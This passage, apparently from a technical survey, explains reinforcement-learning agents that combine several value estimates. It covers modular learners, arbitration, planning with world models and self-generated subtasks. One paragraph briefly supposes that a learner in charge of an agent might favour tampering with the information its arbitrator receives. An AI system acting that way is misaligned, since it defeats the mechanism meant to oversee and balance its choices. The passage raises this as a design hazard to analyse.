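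Attractors also occur in navigation. Laroche and colleagues place an agent with a wall to its south and one fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. The agent earns 1 on the move that reaches a fruit. Going north is therefore worth γ for the northern fruit and γ³ for each of the others, because the agent would have to come back first. Walking into the wall keeps the agent in place and is worth γ² for each fruit, or 3γ² in total. At γ = 0.9, walking into the wall is worth 2.43 and a step towards any fruit is worth about 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall forever. The same happens at any γ between 0.5 and 1.

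The paper identifies two kinds of problem in which attractors cannot arise. In the first, no action is ever worse for any goal than losing one turn. Scheduling can meet this condition because work on one job only delays the others, but navigation does not, because a step towards one place is often a step away from another. The second kind has no negative rewards, no randomness and only moves that the agent can undo. Attractors cannot arise there if γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, the limit is 1/3. An agent with such a low γ hardly considers the future, since a reward three steps away counts for less than 4% of its full value.

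### Making every learner value the same future

Russell and Zimdars had already shown in 2003 how to train every learner on the agent's actual behaviour. An algorithm called Sarsa replaces the learner's favourite next action with the one the agent really takes, a′:

Qⱼ(s, a) ← Qⱼ(s, a) + α[rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′, a′) − Qⱼ(s, a)]

If the agent in the three-action example will take r₁ on its next step, staying is worth 0.9 to learner 1 and nothing to learner 2. The total of 0.9 is less than the 1.0 the agent can get now, so it takes a reward immediately.

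Sarsa would also free an agent that was already stuck. Suppose the total for staying starts at 1.8 and the learning rate α is 1. Each time the agent stays and then stays again, the total falls to 0.9 times its old value, giving 1.62, 1.46, 1.31, 1.18, 1.06 and 0.96. After six updates, staying is worth less than 1, and the agent moves. Under Q-learning, the same experience would have left the total at 1.8.

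Russell and Zimdars showed that training the learners with Sarsa, but not with Q-learning, produces the best policy for the agent as a whole. Even with Sarsa, the agent must trade the goals off against each other, and it may favor the same one every time. If it always takes r₁, it earns no reward for the second goal, and learner 2's estimates correctly predict this.

### Egocentric, agnostic and empathic planning

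Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions a learner can make about the agent's later actions. They call these assumptions planning methods, although no learner searches through a world model. Egocentric planning assumes that the agent will take the actions that are best for the learner's own goal, as Q-learning does. Agnostic planning assumes that every action is equally likely. Empathic planning assumes that the agent will take the action the arbitrator would choose.

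In the three-action example, agnostic planning makes staying worth about 0.43 to each learner, because the agent has a one-in-three chance of taking that learner's reward on each later step. The results for the whole agent are:

| Planning method | Total for staying | Total for taking a reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.80 | 1.00 | Creates attractors |
| Agnostic | 0.86 | 1.00 | Treats safe actions as dangerous |
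| Empathic | 0.90 | 1.00 | Needs to predict the arbitrator |

Agnostic planning cannot create attractors, because every learner averages over the same future actions. However, an agent that uses it will avoid any place where random movement would be dangerous. For example, it would not cross a bridge, since a random walk there is likely to end in a fall. Even so, Harm van Seijen and colleagues used the method in 2017 to beat Ms. Pac-Man, one of the hardest Atari games, with hundreds of learners trained in parallel.

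Empathic planning has the best guarantee, which is that the agent converges to the optimal policy for the combined reward if every learner sees the full state. But designers usually split a task so that each learner can ignore most of the state. A learner that sees only part of the state has to guess what the arbitrator will do, so the proof no longer applies. Laroche and colleagues never saw an agent with such learners fail to converge in their experiments.

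The three methods were tested in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions. At the start of each game, every position except the player's own has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. The player gets a reward of 1 for eating a fruit and −10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. The game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, but a learner for one fruit needs to track only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there, which gives it 152 states.

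With egocentric planning and γ = 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there, moving only to dodge ghosts. It scored barely better than a simple Q-learning baseline. With γ = 0.4, the same method was nearly optimal, even though 0.4 is slightly above the guaranteed limit of 1/3, which is a sufficient but not a necessary condition. Agnostic planning rarely collected all the fruit because it kept the player too far from the ghosts. Empathic planning with γ = 0.9 was also nearly optimal, but it had some trouble with the last fruits and took about 20 steps longer to finish than egocentric planning with γ = 0.4. A single deep network trained on the whole game remained far from optimal.

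The short-sighted agent did well because moving to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this game. It did less well with random noise added to the rewards. A fruit ten steps away is worth about 0.35 at γ = 0.9 but only about 0.0001 at γ = 0.4, where even a little noise can hide it. Empathic planning outperformed egocentric planning even with 100 times the noise variance.

Egocentric values are easier to learn than the agent's true best return, which may explain why researchers kept using them. Laroche and colleagues trained the same network to predict several kinds of value on a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, using only 1,000 examples. Perfect egocentric values would have produced worse behaviour than the true best return, but the network learned them much more easily. Calculating the true return requires finding the best order in which to visit the fruits, whereas an egocentric value depends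 only on the distance to each one. Attractors still caused performance to drop sharply as γ approached 1.

### Why no arbitrator can be fair to incomparable values

Adding values makes sense only if they share a unit. Suppose the rabbit's learners report these values:

| Action | Food | Wolf | Total | Total with wolf values × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach the food | 5 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Run away | 1 | 3 | 4 | 31 |

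Multiplying the wolf learner's values by 10 changes what the rabbit does, even though the learner still ranks the actions in the same order. This matters if different people wrote the two reward functions, each with a scale that made sense on its own.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, prove that no arbitration rule can solve this problem completely. They treat the learners as voters and the actions as candidates, and they apply the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. As Simpkins and Isbell present the result, a good rule should meet five conditions:

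- It works for any set of learners.
- If every learner ranks one action highest, the rule chooses it.
- The choice between two actions does not depend on a third.
- Multiplying one learner's values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- No single learner always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no rule meets all five conditions. Even a reasonable rule such as majority voting can fail. Suppose one learner ranks the options kitchen, study, hall, from best to worst, a second ranks them study, hall, kitchen, and a third ranks them hall, kitchen, study. Two of the three prefer the kitchen to the study, two prefer the study to the hall, and two prefer the hall to the kitchen. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, which the arbitrator has to break by violating one of the conditions.

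The first condition matters because it allows negative values. If all values were positive, the arbitrator could multiply them instead of adding them. Rescaling one learner's values would then multiply every action's product by the same number, so the choice wouldn't change, and the rule would also meet the other conditions. But reward functions usually include penalties. Two large negative values multiply to a large positive one, so the rule might choose an action that is terrible for both goals.

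A common reward scale removes the fourth condition. If one unit of value means the same to every learner, multiplying one learner's values by 10 is a real change in priorities, and the agent should respond to it. Adding the values then meets the other four conditions. However, somebody has to decide how much food is worth a given risk from the wolf. Harsanyi's theorem requires fixed weights on an agent's goals but does not determine what they should be, and Bhat and colleagues' result shows that the learners' own rankings cannot always determine them either. Byrnes's agent avoids this difficulty because one reward function trains all its desires, which therefore share a unit.

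Bhat and colleagues would rather give up the last condition. They propose a "benevolent dictator", a special module that chooses between the others according to the agent's overall good. Simpkins and Isbell built one called Arbi-Q, a reinforcement learner whose actions are to put one of the other learners in charge for a step. Its reward is 1 when the rabbit finds food, 0 when it meets the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When the researchers multiplied the wolf learner's reward by 10, an agent that added Sarsa values settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q's score did not fall. Arbi-Q learned to put the wolf learner in charge when the wolf was near and the food learner in charge otherwise.

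In this test, the agent that added values correctly pursued a sum in which the wolf counted ten times as much as before, but the researchers judged it by a score that kept the wolf's original weight. They also used that score as Arbi-Q's reward. The test shows that a separate reward for the arbitrator protects it from badly scaled learners, but the designers still have to decide how to weigh food against danger when they write that reward.

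Arbi-Q also loses some benefits of the original design. It puts one learner in charge at a time, so it can miss a compromise that no learner ranks first. Its arbitrator may also need to see the full state, which in the rabbit's game would require a table of 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 values. That is half as many as a single learner with four actions would need, but far more than the separate learners need. Later work on the scaling problem, such as *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, uses deep networks and also considers learners with conflicting goals.

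### Evidence that divided agents can do better

Some researchers think competition between learners is useful. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that must keep four internal levels, comparable to food or water, close to a target. Each of four resources is concentrated in its own corner of a grid. The agent starts in the centre and sees only the squares around it. Every level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step, so an agent that stays in one corner runs short of the other three resources. Each agent learns over a single life of 30,000 steps.

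The researchers compared one deep Q-network, trained on a combined reward for all four levels, with four smaller networks, each trained on the reward for one level. Both designs had about 1.09 million parameters in total. The divided agent added its networks' values for each action and chose the action with the highest total. Both agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.5, which had worked best for the undivided agent.

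Reinforcement learners normally need a period of random action to discover their options. The undivided agent did better as the researchers lengthened this period, up to 10,000 steps. The divided agent matched or beat the best undivided agents with almost no random action. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one goal also provides exploration for the others. When the agent goes to a corner because one level is low, the other three learners also learn from what it finds there.

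The divided agent also reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through each agent's life, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value that neither agent had encountered before. Across 50 runs of each design, the divided agent kept the other three levels stable, while the undivided agent's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The separate value functions may explain less of these results than they appear to, because the two agents also had different reward functions. Each learner in the divided agent gets reward for reducing d², where d is the distance of its own level from its target. The undivided agent gets reward for reducing √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), which depends mostly on the largest distance. If two levels are 2 and 1 away from their targets and the others are on target, correcting the smaller deviation gives a reward of 1 in the divided agent but only about 0.12 in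 the undivided one.

The difference is much larger in the test with the fixed level, which was 15 away from its target. Suppose the agent moves another level from 2 away to 1 away. The learner for that level receives a reward of 3, as before. If the combined formula still counted the fixed level, the undivided agent's reward for the same improvement would fall from 3 to about 0.03, leaving it little to learn from, whatever the structure of its value function. A fairer comparison would train the undivided agent on the sum of the four separate rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiments used the same total reward for both designs, and the divided agent had only a slight advantage.

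The divided agent used egocentric planning but did not freeze. Its low discount factor probably helped, since the trap with three fruits appears only when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away counts for about 3% of its full value. The experiment therefore does not show that a far-sighted agent could combine egocentric values safely.

Dulberg and colleagues extended the work in 2023 in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, which reports that the divided design greatly improved agents' ability to meet their needs in various environments. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of research on such internal needs, also discusses results suggesting that independent learners, which compete only when the agent selects an action, are more efficient in complex environments.

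A newer experiment supports dividing control but not values. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) describes an agent with four controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. Each outputs a proposed movement, and a learned arbitrator blends the four. All the controllers share one critic and one reward. The agent has to reach food in a two-dimensional world while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator.

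Over six training runs, the insect-inspired agent had an average return of −2,799, against −3,778 for an undivided network with memory and −4,728 for one without. Its divided network also has special parts for direction and associative memory, which may explain some of the difference. Its returns varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 964 against 628 for the undivided network with memory. The difference between these two networks' average returns is only about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with six runs. None of the agents was good at the task yet. Each step close to the predator lowers the return by at least 25, so a return of −2,799 equals roughly 100 such steps in an episode of at most 256.

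By the end of training, the arbitrator nearly always gave control to one controller at a time, as the training objective rewarded it for doing. This behavior does not show that the arbitrator switched to the right controller when the situation changed. Staples suggests rewarding the agent for using different controllers in different circumstances.

### What a world model would change

None of the agents in these experiments learns a world model. The agents of Russell and Zimdars, Laroche and colleagues, Simpkins and Isbell, and Dulberg and colleagues update action values directly from experience, and Staples trains a policy and a critic, also directly from experience. Satinder Singh and David Cohn published an earlier method in 1998 that combined models of several tasks, but it required a solution to each individual task in advance. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming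 Language*, Simpkins (2017) explains that he combined value functions rather than models because he did not want to require complete knowledge of how the world works.

A planner with an accurate world model could still get stuck if its critics were egocentric, because the world model is not enough to correct their mistaken assumption about how later actions will be chosen. In the three-action example, each critic values the starting state at 1. A planner that looks H steps ahead can simulate staying for all of them and then add the two critics' values, which gives 2γᴴ. It compares this with the reward of 1.0 it could take now. At γ = 0.9, it stays if it looks up to six steps ahead and takes a reward if it looks seven or more. At γ = 0.997, it would have to look at least 231 steps ahead to take a reward. Dreamer 4 uses this value of γ but does not have egocentric critics.

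Correcting that assumption could introduce a different problem when one learner is in charge at a time. An egocentric learner has no incentive to seek more control, because its values already assume that it has full control. A learner trained with Sarsa learns that its own goal does better in states where the arbitrator puts it in charge. If it may choose the next action alone, as in Arbi-Q, it will favour actions that lead to those states. This is harmless in the case of the rabbit's food learner, which will keep away from the wolf. But if the agent could tamper with the information its arbitrator receives, the learner in charge might favour doing that, and with a world model it could find the opportunity without trial and error. An arbitrator that adds corrected values does not create this incentive, because it counts the other goals' losses before it chooses.

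## Several estimates of one goal in MuZero-style and TD-MPC2 agents

An agent with a single goal can hold value estimates that disagree. If it has a world model and a value function, it can simulate any number of steps before applying the value function, and each number of steps gives a separate estimate. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes et al., 2022) calls these estimates an implicit value ensemble and uses the spread between them to find where the agent's knowledge is poor.

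### One world model, one value function, many estimates

To make a k-step estimate for state s, the agent runs its world model k steps ahead while following its policy. It adds up the predicted rewards and then adds the value of the state it has reached:

Vₖ(s) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

With k = 0, the estimate comes from the value function alone. As k grows, the estimate depends more on the world model and less on the value function.

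Suppose γ is 0.9 and the world model predicts no reward for the next two steps. The value function gives 5 for the current state, 4 for the next one and 8 for the one after that.

| Steps simulated | Value of the state reached | Discount | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.81 | 6.48 |

The three estimates have a mean of about 5.03 and a standard deviation of about 1.18. At least two of them must be wrong, because all three are estimates of the same return under the same policy. If the world model and the value function were both accurate, they would satisfy the Bellman equation and every k would give the same number. If the true value is 5 and no reward comes for two steps, the next two states should be worth about 5.56 and 6.17.

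An agent cannot tell from the spread which estimate is wrong, or whether the error comes from the world model or the value function. Filos and colleagues point out that the agent therefore cannot use the spread to choose the best k. An earlier method, STEVE, does weight the different values of k, but it requires training several world models and value functions, while the implicit ensemble needs no extra networks.

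### Where the spread is large

Filos and colleagues first used a 5 × 5 grid and removed from the training data every move into the top left cell. After training, the spread was larger in that cell than in the cells in the training data.

They then trained Muesli, a DeepMind agent with a MuZero-style world model, on five games from Procgen, a suite in which a program generates the levels. After 100 million frames, the spread was always low on the training levels and higher on new ones. Agents trained on more levels showed less spread on the new levels and played them better. This is expected if the spread measures ignorance, but averages over whole sets of levels do not show how well the spread predicts the error in a single state.

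An agent can also use the spread to choose actions. An agent that adds the standard deviation to the mean seeks out states it knows little about, while one that subtracts it avoids them. In the example above, the first agent would value the state at about 6.20 and the second at about 3.85. In the grid, adding the standard deviation made the agent more likely to find the missing cell than acting randomly did. Subtracting it made the agent robust when the researchers made the outcomes of its moves more random.

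A harder test used Dreamer and a simulated walking robot. Every reward below a threshold was set to zero, so an agent that explored badly would rarely find any reward. The best possible score was 1,000, and each result is an average over three runs.

| Agent | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, acting from its policy | 570 | 80 |
| Planning with the mean estimate | 690 | 210 |
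| Planning with the mean plus the spread | 1,000 | 330 |
| The same, with separately trained value functions | 980 | 280 |

Part of the improvement comes from planning before each action, which the ordinary Dreamer agent does not do. Adding the spread also clearly helped at the lower threshold, but at the higher one it added 120 points, which is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference.

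Averaging the estimates can help even if the agent doesn't use their spread. Filos and colleagues tested this on simplified Atari games with the Value Prediction Network, an agent that plans with learned values. In Space Invaders, it scored 97 when they trained it on the average, 54 when they used only the one-step estimate and 29 with only the five-step estimate. In Freeway, the average did no better than the one-step estimate.

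### Estimates that agree and are wrong

Suppose again that no reward comes for two steps. The state two steps ahead has a true value of 0, but the value function estimates it at 10. Temporal-difference learning passes this error back, so the state before it gets a value of 9 and the present state gets 8.1. The three estimates of the present state's value are 8.1, 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Their spread is zero, even though all three are wrong because the present state's true value is also 0.

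Dreamer's value function and world model are especially likely to agree even when the world model is wrong, because Dreamer trains the value function only on sequences that the world model generates. All the estimates in an implicit ensemble also come from the same two networks, so a mistake in one network can shift many of them together. Filos and colleagues suggest adding separately trained networks to make the errors less alike, though this makes the agent larger.

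The spread also cannot detect a conflict between objectives. The cleaning robot's value functions for clean floors and a full battery rank the rooms differently, but if both are accurate, neither will show any spread. A value function that accurately predicts a badly written reward will not show any spread either.

### How planning selects overrated plans

TD-MPC2 chooses an action by sampling many short action sequences, some proposed by its policy. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the discounted value of the state where it ends. It then samples again around the sequences that scored well, takes the first action of the resulting sequence, and repeats the process at the next step.

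This search favors plans that end in states the critic overestimates. Suppose one plan is worth 6 and is scored accurately, while another is worth 4 but ends in a state that the critic overestimates by 3. With γ = 0.9 and three-step plans, the error adds 0.729 × 3 ≈ 2.19 to the second plan's score, raising it to 6.19, so the planner picks the worse plan. If the critic had underestimated that state by 3 instead, the planner would still have picked the better plan.

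The agent normally corrects such an error by carrying out the overrated plan, getting less reward than the critic predicted and lowering the estimate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TD-M(PC)²* that TD-MPC2 often fails to make this correction. The planner chooses the actions the agent takes and learns from, but the critic learns the value of the policy, which would often choose different actions.

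Suppose the cleaning robot has a planner that looks one step ahead, and it can go to a doorway and then turn left or right. Turning left is worth 6. Turning right is worth 2, but the critic's estimate for it is 10. The policy has learned to choose the action with the highest critic estimate, so it would turn right. When the robot reaches the doorway, the planner simulates the right turn and predicts a poor result, so the robot turns left. The robot therefore never gathers data about turning right, and the critic's estimate stays at 10.

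The mistake affects what the robot does before it reaches the doorway. The critic's target for going there is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is calculated as if the policy will choose the next action. The robot will therefore pass up an option worth 7 to go to the doorway, where the planner then collects 6, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 one step earlier. Repeating the trip doesn't correct the mistake, because the target is still 9.

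Lin and colleagues use a similar example with six states. A planning agent that starts on one side always finds the best reward and never visits an overrated state on the other side. If it later starts on that other side, it chooses badly because of the old error. An agent that followed the critic without planning would have gone to the overrated state at once and corrected the estimate.

This resembles the illusion of control. TD-MPC2 has only one goal, but its critic also assumes later actions that the agent will not take.

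### How large the overestimation is

To measure the error, Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the policy acted without the planner. They did this for three training runs per task.

| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot standing | 4 | 15% |
| Simulated dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid on a slide | 61 | 746% |
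| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

An overestimate of 2,159% means that the critic predicted more than 22 times the real return. The error was larger in tasks with more complicated actions, which also have many more actions that the agent has never tried. But the four tasks differ in other ways too, so comparing them cannot show how much of the error comes from the planner. Some of it may be the ordinary overestimation that soft actor-critic uses two critics to limit.

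Lin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the planner can outperform the policy from one round of training to the next. The bound allows earlier errors and gaps to accumulate, but it is very loose, as they acknowledge. With γ = 0.99 and three-step plans, it allows the gap to grow 66-fold in a single round. The theorem shows that the errors might accumulate, and the measurements are better evidence that they do.

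### Keeping the policy close to the planner

Lin and colleagues' remedy takes fewer than ten lines of code. TD-MPC2 normally trains its policy to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values, with a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. The remedy adds a term that rewards the policy for choosing actions the planner was likely to choose. The critic then evaluates a policy closer to the agent's real behaviour, much as training with Sarsa did for agents with several goals. In the doorway example, the policy would learn to turn left and the target would fall from 9 to 5.4.

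The change greatly reduced overestimation in all four tasks. On 14 movement tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of tests for a simulated humanoid with hands, it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score. On seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where TD-MPC2 already did better, the average gain was slight and came mostly from the simulated dog. The researchers also noticed that the new agent moved cautiously, while TD-MPC2 made exaggerated movements.

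A further test supports their explanation. When they trained the policy only to copy the planner, without using the critic, the agent did almost as well on the two tasks they tried. Avoiding unfamiliar actions therefore seems to matter more than training the policy to maximize value. But the policy also proposes action sequences to the planner, so the better scores might partly come from better proposals.

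Researchers have since tried other ways to align the parts of these agents. BMPC trains the policy to imitate the planner, and BOOM trains it both to imitate the planner and to choose actions with high estimated values. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) modifies Lin and colleagues' agent to create PL-MPC, which uses more real rewards in the critic's targets, trains the policy to copy the planner's more successful episodes, and lowers the value of states on which its critics disagree.

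The last change affects only how the planner scores plans. If u is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates for a plan's final state, the planner subtracts a fraction of u, at most half, from that state's value. The fraction is larger when u is high relative to its recent values. Suppose u has recently averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and two plans have equal predicted rewards. The first ends in a state valued at 10 with u = 6, and the second in a state valued at 9 with u = 1. The penalty lowers the first value to about 7.4 and the second to about 8.8, so the planner switches to the second plan.

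These are the average returns on five HumanoidBench tasks, with the standard deviation between training runs:

| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | BOOM | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 ± 122 | 358 ± 152 | 596 ± 63 | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 |
| Slide | 210 ± 39 | 498 ± 18 | 858 ± 43 | 902 ± 24 | 910 ± 7 |
| Sit, hard version | 744 ± 165 | 576 ± 44 | 740 ± 209 | 821 ± 64 | 635 ± 233 |
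| Hurdle | 86 ± 26 | 165 ± 64 | 331 ± 45 | 199 ± 13 | 466 ± 200 |
| Balance, hard version | 102 ± 17 | 104 ± 23 | 102 ± 11 | 98 ± 18 | 387 ± 255 |

The TD-MPC2 scores come from runs of two million steps and the others from three million, so the comparison slightly favours the newer methods. TD-M(PC)² still has a very large lead over TD-MPC2 at running and sliding. It has no lead at balancing, which suggests that the mismatch between planner and policy was not what limited TD-MPC2's score there.

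PL-MPC had a higher average score than TD-M(PC)² on eight of 13 HumanoidBench tasks and a lower one on five. Removing the penalty for disagreement between critics cut PL-MPC's score from 466 to 296 on the hurdle task and from 387 to 206 on the balance task. This is only moderate evidence that the penalty helps, because each version had three training runs and results varied widely between them. On a real robot arm, PL-MPC fitted a wrench over a nut in 23 of 31 attempts and TD-M(PC)² in 19, a difference too small to be conclusive. Boyalakuntla and colleagues treat the critics' disagreement as a rough sign of uncertainty and do not claim that it measures the actual error.

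### World models that serve one value function

The world model's training objective can also differ from the agent's goal. Designers usually train the model to predict what happens next and the policy to earn reward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem objective mismatch. Lambert and others introduced the term in 2020 after finding that more accurate world models often did not lead to higher returns. A model may use much of its capacity on details that do not affect reward. Its small errors can also build up over many simulated steps, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

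Their survey sorts the remedies from 46 papers into four groups. The first corrects for training data that came from an inaccurate model or an outdated policy. The second treats learning the model and choosing actions as one statistical inference problem. The third formulates the whole planning process so that a single objective can train both the model and the choice of actions. The fourth, value equivalence, is the most common in the survey and requires the model to be right only about whatever affects the agent's values.

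Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact definition. A model is value equivalent to the real world, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same result as the real world for

r(s, a) + γ × the average of v(s′)

for every value function v in the set, when averaged over the actions of each policy in the set. The model may predict the wrong next state s′ as long as the average value comes out right.

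One value function constrains a model very little. In a world with ten states, a model has nine free probabilities for each state and action, since the ten must add up to 1. Getting the average value of the next state right for one value function still leaves eight free. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding more value functions and policies shrinks the set of acceptable models until only a perfect one is left. They also show that requiring only correct values is useful when a model is too small to describe the whole world. Training such a model to predict every transition can give it the wrong values, even if a model of the same size could have got them right.

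As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and the policy its search produces, but does not train the predicted states to match a target of their own. TD-MPC2 also trains the predicted state to match its internal representation of the real next state, though it learns that representation partly from rewards and values.

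In an agent with several goals, a model trained for one value function may leave out information that another needs. Suppose the cleaning robot weights cleaning at 0.7 and battery at 0.3, and its designers train the world model only on the weighted total. Going to the kitchen leads to a state worth 6 for cleaning and 1 for battery, for a weighted total of 4.5. The model could instead predict a state worth 3 for cleaning and 8 for battery, which has the same total. This error does no harm while the weights stay fixed.

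If the weights swap at night, the real state is worth 2.5, but the predicted one is worth 6.5. The robot may go to the kitchen to recharge and find no charger there. Training the model on the two values separately would prevent this. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is right for each of several value functions, it is also right for any weighted sum of them.

Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, found signs that such models are unreliable outside the task they were trained for. Training the value function further on sequences that Muesli's world model imagined consistently made the agent worse at Atari games and the puzzle game Sokoban. Earlier researchers had succeeded on Atari with the same kind of training when their model learned to predict observations, but they used different agents, so the type of model may not be the only reason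 for the different results.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's usual training method can favour the wrong model when the model predicts chance events. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A correct model samples each state half the time, so its sample differs from the actual outcome half the time, and its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an average squared error of 25, so training favours it.

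The same method can damage the value function even if the world model is perfect. It compares the value of the imagined state with the value of the real one, and when the two states differ, it pulls both values towards 5, so the agent could no longer tell the good outcome from the bad one. MuZero and TD-MPC2 avoid this problem because their models predict a single outcome. For models that include chance, Voelcker and colleagues subtract the extra variance from the model's error and train the value function separately by temporal-difference learning.

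### Training for agreement or weighting by uncertainty

An accurate model and value function always agree, so one might train them to agree. Farquhar and colleagues do this on imagined sequences, where V(s) should equal r + γV(s′). The effect depends on which sides of this equation the training changes. Agents performed poorly on Atari and Sokoban when training changed both sides, probably because they could satisfy the equation by predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere. Agents did better than ordinary Muesli in five of six games when training held r + γV(s′) fixed and changed V(s), along with the model that had predicted s. On the full set of 57 Atari games, the gain was modest.

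The agents also continued to train on real experience. This is essential because agreement between two parts of an agent does not make either of them accurate. In small artificial worlds, when an agent started with a poor reward model, training for agreement lost its benefit faster than training the value function alone did. Errors could pass from the reward model into the predictions of future states, and from there into the values. Training for agreement also makes the spread of the estimates less useful as a warning, since it can shrink the spread without removing the error.

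Another approach lets the estimates disagree but gives less weight to the uncertain ones. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020), the world model predicts its own uncertainty at each simulated step. The estimate with h simulated steps gets a weight proportional to exp(−σ²ₕ/τ), where σ²ₕ is the total uncertainty over those steps and a smaller τ reduces the weight of uncertain estimates more. With τ = 0.1 and total uncertainties of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.4, the estimates for one, two and three steps get weights of about 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02.

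In tests on Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm has to swing itself up, ordinary planning badly damaged learning when the world model had only 4 or 16 hidden units. With the weights, the same small models helped the agent learn faster than one that did no planning, and its final performance was just as good.

Measuring uncertainty instead by how much several separately trained world models disagreed worked about as well at first, but performance collapsed later in training, presumably because the models had all settled on similar wrong predictions. They were too small to represent the task correctly, so more data brought their predictions closer together without making them accurate. A model that predicts its own uncertainty can learn that it is often wrong in a familiar situation. Disagreement between models is more useful in unfamiliar situations, and combining the two measures tracked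 the real error best.

Abbas and colleagues' result qualifies the earlier claim that enough experience should shrink a disagreement between estimates. Experience can shrink the disagreement without correcting the mistake if the networks are too small or, as in TD-MPC2, if the agent never tries the actions it misjudges.

### Whether the estimates conflict

The k-step estimates would all be equal if they were accurate, so their objectives do not conflict. The critics that PL-MPC compares all estimate the return from the same reward and policy, so their objectives do not conflict either.

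TD-MPC2's planner and policy are harder to classify. In the doorway example, going to the doorway is worth 5.4 if the planner chooses the next action, but only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if the policy does. Both values are accurate for the behaviour they describe. If the robot could get 3 elsewhere, the doorway would be the better choice under the first value but not the second, so strictly speaking they conflict. However, both values are based on the same rewards and differ only in the robot's assumed next action. Weakening either the planner or the policy would not benefit the other, and the difference disappears once the policy learns to turn left. It is more useful to treat this as an estimate made for the wrong policy, unless the actor and critic have come to track different goals.

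Value equivalence could cause more lasting trouble in an agent that has several goals. If its world model is too small to represent everything, training will favour the details that matter most to the heavily weighted goals. The agent may then fail to predict that a plan will drain its battery, so the goal of keeping the battery charged will influence the agent's choices less than the goal's weight implies. More data would not necessarily help, because the goals would still compete for the model's limited capacity even though their weights stay fixed.

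## Planning agents that set their own subtasks

The designers of the agents described so far decided what each value function would estimate. Some researchers want agents to do this by inventing their own subtasks, such as reaching a doorway, and training a value function for each. The agent could then plan in large steps, such as "go to the kitchen", instead of single movements. But it would also contain value functions that its designers never specified, and these could favour different actions from the value function that estimates its real reward.

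Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls his proposed agent that sets its own subtasks OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned course of action with its own stopping rule, and the knowledge consists of predictions about what each option leads to. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) lists this design as the eleventh of twelve research steps. Sutton later presented it as a route to superintelligence in a talk that Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises.

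### From a subtask to a plan

OaK builds up its options in five steps, which would all run at the same time. For the cleaning robot, they might look like this:

1. **Feature construction.** The agent forms features, which are numbers that describe the state. One feature might be 1 when the robot is in the study doorway and 0 everywhere else.
2. **Subtask.** The agent picks a feature that seems to matter for reward and sets itself the task of finishing where that feature is high.
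3. **Option.** It learns a value function for the subtask, together with a policy and a stopping rule that do well on it.
4. **Model.** It learns to predict how much reward it will collect during the option and where it will be when the option stops.
5. **Planning.** The planner treats the whole option as one step.

The agent would also track how useful each part is. If an option's model never helped the planner, the agent would delete the option and its subtask and try a different feature.

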